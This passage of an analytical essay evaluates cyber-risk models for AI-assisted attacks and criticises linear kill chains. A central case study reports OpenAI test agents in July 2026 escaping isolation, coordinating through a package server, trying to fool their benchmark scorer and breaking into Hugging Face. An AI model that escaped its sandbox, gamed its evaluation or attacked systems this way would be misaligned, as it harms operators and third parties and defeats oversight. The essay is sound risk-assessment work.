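The word "given" accounts for dependence between steps. The same dependence complicates cyber-range results, where good credentials make later steps easier. To keep the questions manageable, Murray and colleagues ask experts to consider only the previous tactic. The result is exact if an attacker can reach a tactic only by succeeding at all the earlier ones, and approximate otherwise.

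Suppose an attack requires five tactics. The table shows what happens when AI improves one of them or all of them.

| Chance at each tactic | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 60% at all five | 7.8% |
| 100% at one, 60% at the other four | 13.0% |
| 80% at all five | 32.8% |

Perfecting one tactic increases an attack's chance of success by two-thirds, while a smaller improvement at every tactic more than quadruples it. Even a rise from 60% to 66% at each tactic would make attacks 61% more likely to succeed. An evaluator who gave a model 50 tasks per tactic could easily mistake a gain of six percentage points for random variation.

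Cost savings, by contrast, add up, so AI that helps with a stage taking 3% of the budget can save at most 3%. A single tactic can have a much larger effect on the chance of success. A novice with an 80% chance of success at each of four tactics but only a 1% chance at the fifth would complete the whole attack about 0.4% of the time. If AI raised the chance at the fifth tactic to 80%, the attack would succeed 32.8% of the time, an 80-fold increase.

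### One ransomware scenario in numbers

Murray and colleagues publish their full estimates for ransomware attacks on smaller businesses carried out without AI. The attackers break in through a flaw in a system exposed to the internet, steal data, encrypt the originals and demand payment. The table leaves out the two tactics fixed at 100%.

| Tactic | Most likely chance of success | 5th to 95th percentile |
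|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and Control | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact (encrypting the data) | 80% | 60–90% |
| Impact (getting the ransom paid) | 30% | 15–50% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives a 6.4% chance of encrypting the data and a 1.9% chance of being paid. The model assumes that about 10 groups each make 200 attempts per year, which gives roughly 130 completed attacks and 38 paid ransoms per year.

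The number of groups is very uncertain. Murray and colleagues begin with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who attack with ransomware supplied by others. They then estimate how many are groups of the right size, attack businesses of the right size, both steal and encrypt data, and break in through software flaws. They arrive at 10, with a range from 1 to 40.

The number of attempts per year is also uncertain. An estimate of the group's working time gives 150, historical data give 350, and a guess about how often members need to be paid to stay motivated gives 400. The historical figure assumes that an affiliate is one person in a group of ten, but the model counts an affiliate as a whole group when calculating the number of actors. If most affiliates in the historical data were groups, the figure would be closer to 35. The two higher estimates also assume that about 10% of attacks succeed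 technically, but the table implies 6.4%.

Mistakes like these would badly distort a forecast of total losses. They matter less for the estimated effect of AI, because Murray and colleagues report it as the risk with AI divided by the risk without it. If the true number of groups is 30, both figures may be too low by the same proportion, which would leave the ratio unchanged.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

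No data connect a benchmark score to an attacker's chance of getting into a company's network, so Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate the connection for two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of 40 CTFs, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real flaws for which software projects offered rewards. Murray and colleagues ranked its tasks with help from a language model and had a security expert check part of the ranking.

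Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert imagined attackers with an AI system that could solve a particular task and every easier one, then estimated a factor such as the chance of achieving Initial Access. They gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The nine experts covered only the scenario about ransomware against smaller businesses. Each made 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with a discussion between the rounds.

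For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues simulated the experts by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five specialists, including a malware analyst and a defender of company networks. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

To estimate the effect of 2025's AI, Murray and colleagues also had to place real models on the scale of tasks, even though models do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. OpenAI's o3, running in the Codex agent harness, had found the flaws in five BountyBench tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would take the total past 113. Murray and colleagues therefore treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

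The human experts had considered five tasks, and their estimate for 2025's AI had to use the hardest one below that limit. The paper gives the chosen task's rank as 13 in one place and 16 in another. If 16 is correct, the task was above the limit, and the experts' estimate assumes a more capable model than it should.

Murray and colleagues combined the estimates by Monte Carlo sampling, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. They turned each expert's ranges into probability distributions. In each run, they picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values. The results of all the runs form a spread of possible losses. Because each run uses only one expert, a pessimist's high estimates stay together, so the spread reflects how far the experts disagree overall.

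### Where the estimates rise

None of the four factors explains most of the increase across the scenarios. The number of attempts per actor is never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts thought that more attacks would draw more police attention. The results show no consistent advantage for unskilled or skilled attackers.

Murray and colleagues paired some scenarios to see whether AI would help attackers move to bigger targets. For ransomware, the number of groups attacking small businesses rose, while the number attacking large companies barely changed. For electricity companies, more attackers went after the large ones, but successful attacks increased more against the small ones. Neither pair gives clear evidence of a shift to better-defended targets.

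The size of the increases depends heavily on who estimated them. Human experts and simulated experts both assessed ransomware against smaller businesses. Their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of attackers, attempts and dollars were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, the published increases are far below what human experts would have estimated. The human experts could also be wrong, since nobody knows the true values.

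The human experts disagreed about whether AI would bring in more attackers. Some thought the main barriers to joining a ransomware operation were not technical. LockBit, once the most active ransomware supplier, asked affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if it comes from a group they have heard of. Others thought newcomers could work alone with freely available old ransomware code. A better hacking benchmark would not settle this, which supports Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument that evaluators also have to study how attackers behave.

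The results by tactic are less clear than the report's summary suggests. The summary lists Execution, Impact and Initial Access as the three tactics where AI helps most. The detailed results add Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation, and show no consistent pattern across scenarios. Initial Access is among the most important tactics in many scenarios, but in some its estimated chance of success falls.

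This ranking partly reflects the method, because Murray and colleagues did not ask how AI would change a factor whose chance of success was already at least 85%. In the ransomware scenario, the five tactics in the detailed results are exactly those with at least one estimate below 85%, so Discovery, Collection, Command and Control and Exfiltration could not appear on the list. Leaving them out makes little difference to total risk, since raising a tactic's chance of success from 85% to 100% makes the attack at most 18% more likely to succeed. But the ranking shows where an attacker had room to improve, as well as where AI is good at helping.

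Each tactic's score is also its share of the total change within a scenario. Suppose AI raises the chance of success at Initial Access from 60% to 80% and at Lateral Movement from 65% to 70%, and changes nothing else. On the logarithmic scale that Murray and colleagues use, Initial Access accounts for about 80% of the change. A tactic can have the same 80% share in a scenario where AI changes little, so a high share is not evidence of a large effect.

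### Why some estimates fall

AI could in principle make attackers less effective. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools of 2025 quality might slow down or mislead a top state's cyber unit, and the false findings in the GTG-1002 campaign show that this can happen. But a skilled group could stop using a tool that made its work worse, as the simulated experts partly acknowledged.

Murray and colleagues also blame the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. The estimates without AI often have a long upper tail, meaning the true value is probably modest but could be very high. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

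The formula Murray and colleagues use for quantities such as the number of attackers shows the effect:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the lowest, most likely and highest estimates of the number of groups are 1, 10 and 40, the expected number is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely number but narrows the range to 7–13, the expected number falls to 10. This is a 26% drop, even though the expert never suggested that AI would deter any groups.

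Small falls like this multiply just as improvements do, so if each of the four factors drops by 10%, the total drops by 34%. All four factors fell in the espionage scenario. The two apparent reductions in risk are therefore poor evidence that AI made attackers less dangerous, and the same problem may have made some of the seven increases look too small.

The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less help from an AI system that could solve a harder task than from one limited to easier tasks. These predictions contradicted the rules of the exercise, under which the stronger system could do everything the weaker one could. Murray and colleagues suggest that the language model may have reacted to how relevant the named task seemed.

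### Thresholds based on risk

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions for now, but hope regulators will eventually define acceptable risk in terms of expected harm. Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have a similar aim in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). They reviewed AI companies' thresholds for cyber risk and found that many rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with little connection to evidence of harm.

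Most of the reviewed thresholds describe an ability, such as finding zero-days. Meta starts with an outcome, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and works back to the abilities that outcome would require. Magic, an AI company, is unusual in giving a number. Its threshold includes a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to discover new zero-days or break critical infrastructure.

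Jackson and colleagues propose setting thresholds with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. In their phishing example, the variables could include how convincing a message is, how many messages attackers send and how often filters stop them. If new evidence showed that filters had improved, an analyst could update that part of the network and recalculate the risk.

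SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, in which benchmark scores inform the estimated chance of success at each tactic. They are simple for Bayesian networks, because they mainly multiply these chances together. Murray and colleagues note that their network can't answer every question about how the tactics are related, such as how likely success at one tactic is given success at another. Jackson and colleagues put more emphasis on combining different kinds of evidence, including tests of models and information about real attackers, and on updating the network as evidence arrives. SaferAI has gone further in producing estimates across different kinds of attack.

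Jackson and colleagues do not propose a threshold, and expected harm may be the wrong basis for one. A guaranteed loss of $10 million has the same expected value as a 1% chance of losing $1 billion, but a government might reasonably worry much more about the second. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses will exceed a given amount. Their models are least reliable for that purpose, because experts find rare disasters especially hard to estimate.

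### Missing tests, fixed defences and old scores

Phishing and invoice fraud had the largest increase in estimated risk, but neither benchmark tests social engineering. The simulated experts therefore had to infer how well an AI system could deceive an accounts department from how well it solved security puzzles or found software flaws. Some of the human experts doubted that such inferences still work. They argued that earlier models tended to be good or bad at everything, whereas newer training methods can make a model much better at coding without making it much better at writing or negotiation.

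The result also conflicts with Lukošiūtė and Swanda's evidence that better email writing had little effect on phishing. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the fraud scenario also includes researching the victim and altering a real invoice. Controlled trials of AI-assisted fraud would be better evidence than a hacking benchmark or national counts of phishing.

Success at repeated tactics is also hard to estimate. An attacker may have to move between machines several times, but the model uses one probability for all the moves together. If three moves each have a 90% chance of success and don't affect one another, the combined chance is 73%, but it rises to 90% if a method that works once always works again. The experts had to imagine how many moves an attack would take, judge how far each depended on the last, and combine these judgments in their heads. Murray and colleagues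 accept that this may have made the estimates worse.

The models assume that defences do not improve as attackers adopt AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for a year or two, but small defensive improvements also compound across tactics. In the example with five tactics, reducing the attacker's chance of success at each tactic from 80% to 70% would cut the overall chance from 32.8% to 16.8%. The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system's abilities. If safeguards kept some attackers out, the calculation would need another factor for the chance of getting access.

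The estimates for "current" AI are now out of date. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench's tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of those it attempted in 2025. The BountyBench score was already old when Murray and colleagues used it, because the public leaderboard did not include the newest models. Since then, models have completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company. SaferAI's second set of estimates, for an AI system that can solve essentially all the tasks in both benchmarks, is probably a better guide to the strongest models of 2026. Its estimates of total risk are significantly higher than those for 2025.

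Murray and colleagues designed the method so that anyone could enter a new benchmark score without consulting the experts again. This works only until models reach the top of the scale. A model that barely solves the hardest task gets the same risk estimate as one that could solve much harder tasks. Extending the scale would require harder tasks and new estimates from experts, who would have to predict what attackers would do with abilities no model has yet had.

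## Where linear stage models misdescribe AI-assisted attacks

A linear stage model treats an attack as a series of steps that one attacker completes in order. Security specialists criticised this model long before AI agents could carry out attacks, and the agents of 2026 have added new problems with it. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They worked on many steps at once, shared what they found, and started from inside OpenAI's own systems. The attack is a good test of stage models because OpenAI and an outside research group have both published detailed accounts of what the agents did and in what order.

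### Objections older than AI

Most of the kill chain describes how malware crosses the boundary of the victim's network. Giora Engel argued in 2014 that this encourages defenders to focus on the boundary and on blocking malware. Other critics pointed out that the earliest stages happen outside the victim's network, where the victim can do little about them. Because the last stage covers so much, the model gives the least detail about the period when a defender could still limit the damage.

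The model also fits insiders badly. An employee who copies secret files from a system he uses every day skips the delivery and exploitation stages. An outsider with a stolen password looks much the same. Matt Devost concluded in 2015 that defenders should think of every attacker as a potential insider.

A third complaint is that these models treat an attack as a single pass from beginning to end. The security company FireEye stressed that a threat does not end after one cycle, but its own chain, which had separate steps for stealing credentials and keeping access, was still linear.

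The kill chain can still help investigators analyse an attack whose route they already know. In 2014, for example, staff of a US Senate committee applied it to the theft of customer data from the retailer Target, where the attackers had got in with a supplier's stolen credentials. The staff found several stages at which Target's controls had failed to stop or detect the attack.

Paul Pols developed the Unified Kill Chain in 2017, with the Dutch security company Fox-IT and Leiden University, to answer these criticisms. It merges Lockheed Martin's stages and MITRE's tactics into 18 ordered phases that cover an attacker's actions outside and inside the network. Lateral movement is a separate phase. An attack doesn't have to include every phase.

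Pols's 18 phases fix the compression, but they are still listed in the order of a typical attack. The attackers in Albania took email out of the network months before their burst of surveying and credential theft, so an analyst using the phases would have to move back and forth along the list. The longer list also doesn't show which phases depend on which.

ATT&CK's tactics are unordered, which avoids imposing a false sequence on an attack but also leaves out real dependencies between steps. For example, ATT&CK doesn't record that an attacker can't use a stolen password before stealing it. In *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, Happe and Cito (2025) describe the kill chain as giving phases without concrete attacks, and ATT&CK as giving techniques without an overall strategy.

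### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment, but all of them could install software from the same internal package server, and they learned to leave messages for one another on it.

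METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

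The first public account was much simpler. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) summarises what Hugging Face disclosed before anyone knew whose agents were responsible: a malicious dataset exploited weaknesses in the company's data processing, and the agent then gained higher permissions and moved through the internal network. This account fits the kill chain quite well, with delivery and exploitation followed by later stages.

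The table follows the fuller account in OpenAI's incident report, with some details from METR.

| Date | Steps towards control of Hugging Face's systems | Other work at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 July | Agents reached the internet through a flaw in the package server | Some built the message board; others looked for ways to fool the benchmark's scorer; one group tried to plant a modified program in OpenAI's own test systems |
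| 10 July | An agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board | Agents tried to open accounts and asked for access to private datasets |
| 11 July | A malicious dataset exposed production credentials; agents then ran their own code on a server and gained full control of one machine | Agents in separate tests repeated the first exploit; another found a second way to read the server's memory |
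| 12 July | Agents gained administrator-level access across several clusters of machines | Agents copied out secrets and private benchmark data |
| 13 July | Agents read private source code and altered a private repository | Others used a new flaw to run code on OpenAI's package server |

The steps in the middle column form a real sequence because most of them depended on an earlier step. The agents had to reach the internet before they could find the exposed credentials there, and they needed an account with upload permission before they could publish a malicious dataset. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

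The activities in the right-hand column ran in parallel, and much of that work contributed nothing to the break-in. OpenAI says that the attempt to plant a modified program in its test systems was separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. METR estimates that once the attack was fully under way, about 60% of the board's messages and files related to it, so a good deal of other work continued.

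A stage table of the break-in would show one attacker and one success at each stage. It would leave out the failed attempts, the duplicated work and the hundreds of agents behind each entry. For example, one GPT-5.6 agent got code running on a different server but could not extend its access from there. A table that recorded only whether the attackers had achieved "Privilege Escalation" would omit this failure.

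The table would also depend on whose network the analyst was defending. The attack began with delivery for Hugging Face, but from OpenAI's side, agents had already exploited a flaw and broken out of isolation by then, and the package server was a victim. Neither investigation discusses this problem, but it follows from their accounts. The usual stage models describe an attack on one victim, while here the agents used the first victim's systems to attack the second.

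Command and control also fits awkwardly. Lockheed Martin's definition assumes a server that the attacker runs, but the compromised servers at Hugging Face collected their instructions from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. An analyst could still use the label, but a defender who took the definition literally would watch for traffic to the wrong place.

The attackers' objective would be hard to guess from any such table. The agents copied private benchmark data, which looks like ordinary theft or espionage. OpenAI says that they were trying to find solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because they believed it would check whether they had obtained each flag in the intended way. (OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so they could have submitted the flags they already had.)

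The two reports agree on the broad sequence, but METR did not verify OpenAI's account. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and warns that its analysis may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The surviving messages are strong evidence that work ran in parallel, but judgements about how well the agents organised that work are less certain.

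### Loops and parallel work

OpenAI concludes that organisations should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks "proceed linearly" or need continuous human direction. The weeks before the break-in are stronger evidence for this than the break-in itself. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the package server. Their heavy use made it unavailable on 4 July, after which OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July agents had reached the internet through a different flaw and built a new message board.

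Hutchins and colleagues claim that one mitigation disrupts the chain, but in this case the disruption lasted about a day. Their method also relies on attackers reusing their tools when they return, whereas these agents found a different way out.

Discovery also happened repeatedly. Each newly compromised server sent back a description of itself, which agents could use to decide where to go next. In Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, describes the agent as mapping out what it could do. In 2025, GTG-1002's agents also mapped many systems at once.

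Defenders of stage models can fairly answer that human intruders also return to earlier stages, and that several people can work on one network. OpenAI says that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". METR's chart of the board's activity also shows a familiar progression, from the first exploit to running code to taking over clusters.

A linear account can summarise the route that worked, but it is a poor guide to how fast attackers will recover when defenders block that route. Blocking still works at a point that every route has to pass through. After Hugging Face cut off access to its infrastructure on 13 July, the agents could do no more there, although many of their runs had already ended the day before.

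### Planning and coordination

An attacker's plan determines which tactic comes next, so better planning can help throughout an attack without appearing under any tactic. Happe and Cito reviewed 19 papers on hacking with language models, which described 18 prototypes, several with a separate planning component. Only six papers analysed smaller steps within a task, and the field had no shared definition of a "sub-task", so the researchers who analysed these steps were counting different things.

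On OpenAI's message board, one agent did much of the planning for the group. METR estimates that this agent sent about 10% of all work assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that it originated. Some agents accepted experiments that would probably ruin their own task to get information for the others. An evaluator who scored agents individually would record a failure for an agent whose experiment had helped hundreds of others.

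A simple calculation shows how sharing results can matter more than skill. Suppose an attack has five steps, an agent has a 10% chance at each, and each of 20 agents gets one try. If they work separately, the chance that any of them completes all five steps is about 0.02%. Now suppose that whenever one agent completes a step, all 20 can start on the next. The chance that at least one succeeds at a given step is

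1 − (1 − 0.1)²⁰ ≈ 88%

and the chance that the group completes all five is about 52%. No agent has become any better at any step. (The calculation assumes that failures are independent and alert nobody. Copies of one model will often fail in the same way, so the real gain would be smaller.)

Sharing between agents can also replace Persistence. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server. They used these to regain administrator access, and OpenAI notes that they did not need to maintain an implant. A test of whether one agent can keep its access after a restart would miss this.

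ATT&CK has no tactic for planning, for good reasons. It is meant to help defenders detect behaviour, and planning leaves few traces on a victim's network. Defenders have also done without a label for the managers of human criminal groups. Evaluators can measure planning indirectly by checking whether an agent completes a whole cyber range.

However, a range with one agent would not have tested the coordination seen in July. It is still unclear how much that coordination helped. The agents got into conflicts and duplicated work, and METR never saw them achieve their main aim of fooling the scorer in a general way. But METR credits them with several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone.

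### More attacks and faster attacks

Murray and colleagues distinguish "efficacy uplift", a better chance that an attack succeeds, from "volume uplift", an increase in the number of attacks. A table of success rates by tactic shows only the first. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and 2% succeed, giving 20 successful attacks. If AI lets them make 10,000 attempts at the same success rate, 200 succeed. Harm could rise tenfold without changing any entry in the table.

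Speed can have a similar effect. If a company takes 24 hours to investigate a serious alert, it has many chances to interrupt an intruder who spends 14 months in the network, as the attackers in Albania did. It might have none against an intruder who goes from one server to controlling several clusters in 13 hours, even if each stage has the same chance of success and leaves the same traces in both cases.

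This argument against stage models is an inference from how Murray and colleagues separate the factors. They do not make the argument themselves, and their formula already includes the number of actors and attempts. Volume may also result from changes at particular stages, as in Rodriguez and colleagues' "throughput uplift".

The objection therefore applies to anyone who treats the table of stages as a complete measure of risk. Speed is harder to add to the table than volume, because its value to the attacker depends on how quickly the defender reacts. An evaluator would have to record how long each step took and compare the total with the response times of real security teams.

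### Changes of route

Attackers can switch to a cheaper route, which Google DeepMind's cost survey does not allow for. If route A costs C_A in total and route B costs C_B, then

attacker's cost = the smaller of C_A and C_B

Suppose a criminal group can break in with an exploit for $100,000, including $60,000 for the exploit itself. Deceiving an employee into giving up access would cost $120,000, including $80,000 for research and conversation, so the group uses the exploit. If AI then cuts the cost of research and conversation by 75%, the deception costs $60,000 in total, and the group switches to it and saves 40%.

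An evaluator who measured only the exploit route would report no saving. Exploit development would still look like the bottleneck, and a defender might spend heavily on making exploits harder to develop without affecting this group.

The July attack gives some evidence that agents can change routes quickly. METR describes hundreds of agents leaving other projects for Hugging Face after one of them reproduced the first exploit and posted it. When OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct connection to the internet, it went through the package server instead. But these agents were responding to an opening and had no dollar budget, so their behavior doesn't show whether criminals have changed routes because AI made some stages cheaper. The argument that criminals will do so is an inference from the economics.

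Rodriguez and colleagues partly anticipated the problem, since the first step of their framework is to update the basket of attacks as attackers change their habits. These updates would have to keep pace with AI models. A defender who uses their published cost shares in 2026 assumes that past attack routes are still the cheapest.

### Agents that start inside

The agents did not need delivery or initial access to attack OpenAI, because OpenAI had put them on its own machines and given them credentials for the package server. The objection that the kill chain describes insider attacks poorly therefore applies fully to them. OpenAI does not make this argument itself, but its account of where the agents started supports it.

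Agents inside a company also start without having decided to attack it. The kill chain starts with an adversary choosing targets, and ATT&CK catalogues adversaries' methods. The agents at OpenAI started with tests to pass, many of them impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

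OpenAI later measured how often a model would try to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could drop more than a hundredfold with the system prompt and agent harness from the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't claim that this change made the agent less skilled. A test of skill at each stage can't detect such a difference, so evaluators who worry about agents inside a company also have to test how readily those agents attack.

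ATT&CK fits these attacks better than the kill chain does, because it doesn't require every attack to include Initial Access. AISI's ranges are also suitable, since they start after the attacker has gained access. But the agents could skip Initial Access only for the first victim. To get into Hugging Face, they needed exposed credentials and a malicious dataset, as an outside attacker might.

Risk estimates need more adjustment. In their ransomware example, Murray and colleagues give Initial Access a 60% chance of success. For an attacker who already has access, that probability becomes 100%, and the chance of encrypting the victim's data rises from 6.4% to about 10.7%. Their scenarios cover people who misuse AI, so an agent that attacks its own operator would need a separate scenario with a different estimate of the number of "actors".

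### Attack graphs and kill chains for AI systems

An attack graph is the most direct alternative to a linear stage model. Each point represents something the attacker has, such as a password or control of a machine, and each arrow represents an action that leads from one point to another. The graph can contain loops and several routes to the same goal, and many agents can be at different points at once. Irregular's scenarios are based on attack trees, a related but simpler structure.

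The graph keeps the useful part of Lockheed Martin's idea, which is that a defender can stop an attack by blocking part of it. The defender looks for a "cut", a set of arrows whose removal leaves no route from the start to the goal. A kill chain has only one route, so blocking any stage is a cut. In the July attack, blocking internet access would have been a cut, because the agents could not reach Hugging Face without it. Revoking only one of the 14 exposed credentials would not have been a cut, because the other 13 might still have worked.

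But a graph can include only the routes its author knows about. OpenAI blocked known routes through the package server on 5 and 6 July, and the agents then used a flaw that nobody had recorded. A graph drawn on 7 July would have omitted that route. Graphs also require a lot of detail, which is why Murray and colleagues rejected attack trees. Graphs are more practical for a single network, where tools such as BloodHound draw part of the graph automatically.

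Two other proposals, NVIDIA's AI kill chain and the "promptware" kill chain, keep the chain but describe attacks on AI systems, such as using malicious text to take control of a company's assistant. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the security of agents themselves from the use of agents in cyberattack and defence. The new kill chains concern the first. They could help a company protect its chatbot, but they were not designed to show how much a model helps someone break into an ordinary network.

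Even when AI is the target, stages are only one way to sort attacks. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, found that earlier classifications of prompt injection and similar attacks used incompatible principles, including kill chain stage, how the text reaches the model and the kind of damage done. They propose sorting prompt injections by how the text subverts the model, which would ignore the order of steps in an attack.

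The July attack falls under both subjects. The agents attacked ordinary servers, so a model of AI as the attacker fits best. Yet many joined after reading messages from other agents, and OpenAI says that such messages caused agents to deviate from their goal. For an agent that found the message board, this was a little like prompt injection from another agent. Xu and colleagues list the spread of malicious information between agents as a threat to the agents themselves. An analyst would need to consider such threats to explain why 700 agents took part, and would need ATT&CK or a graph to explain how they got in.

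### Vocabulary, checklist and causal model

People use stage models in three ways, each of which depends on different assumptions. As a shared vocabulary, a stage model only has to give people the same names for the same actions. As a checklist, it has to list everything that a tester or defender should consider. As a causal model, it has to predict what will happen to an attack when one part becomes easier or harder. The table gives a judgement of how much each objection weakens each use.

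| Objection | Shared vocabulary | Checklist for coverage | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, perimeters and insiders | Damages the kill chain; ATT&CK copes | Damages the kill chain; ATT&CK copes | Defeats the kill chain for insiders |
| Loops and parallel work | Little damage | Little damage | Defeats a fixed order, but some steps still depend on others |
| Planning and coordination | Leaves some important work without a name | Defeats any claim to be complete | Defeats a model that treats agents as working alone |
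| Number and speed of attacks | Little damage | Shows that volume and time are missing | Defeats the model unless the analyst adds them |
| Changes of route | Little damage | Little damage if the list covers the new route | Defeats predictions based on old bottlenecks |
| Agents that start inside | Damages the kill chain; ATT&CK copes | Shows that willingness to attack is missing | Defeats any requirement for delivery or initial access |

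ATT&CK remains useful as a vocabulary for AI-assisted attacks. Its labels adequately describe most of what the agents did to Hugging Face, and a security team that has never tested an AI model would understand them. The kill chain describes the attack less well because its last stage covers so much.

A checklist of tactics is hard to defend as complete, but an evaluator can keep it and add tests for planning, coordination among agents and willingness to attack without instructions. These additions would not solve the separate problem of covering the many techniques under each tactic.

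The objections do the most damage to causal uses of stage models, and much of AI evaluation depends on such uses. People use a causal model when they infer from an AI's high score at a costly stage that attacks will become cheaper, or from its failure at one stage that it is safe. Both inferences assume a known route, a known number of attackers and no way around the difficult step.

Multiplying the chances across tactics is still reasonable for one well-defined route. An analyst who knows of a second route has to include it. If two independent routes each have a 6.4% chance of success and an attacker tries both, the combined chance is

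1 − (1 − 0.064)² ≈ 12.4%

Blocking one of them completely would then only halve the risk, whereas doing so in a single chain would eliminate it. If the attacker can also find routes that are not on the analyst's list, as OpenAI's agents did the day after testing resumed, even the 6.4% estimate of the remaining risk is too low.
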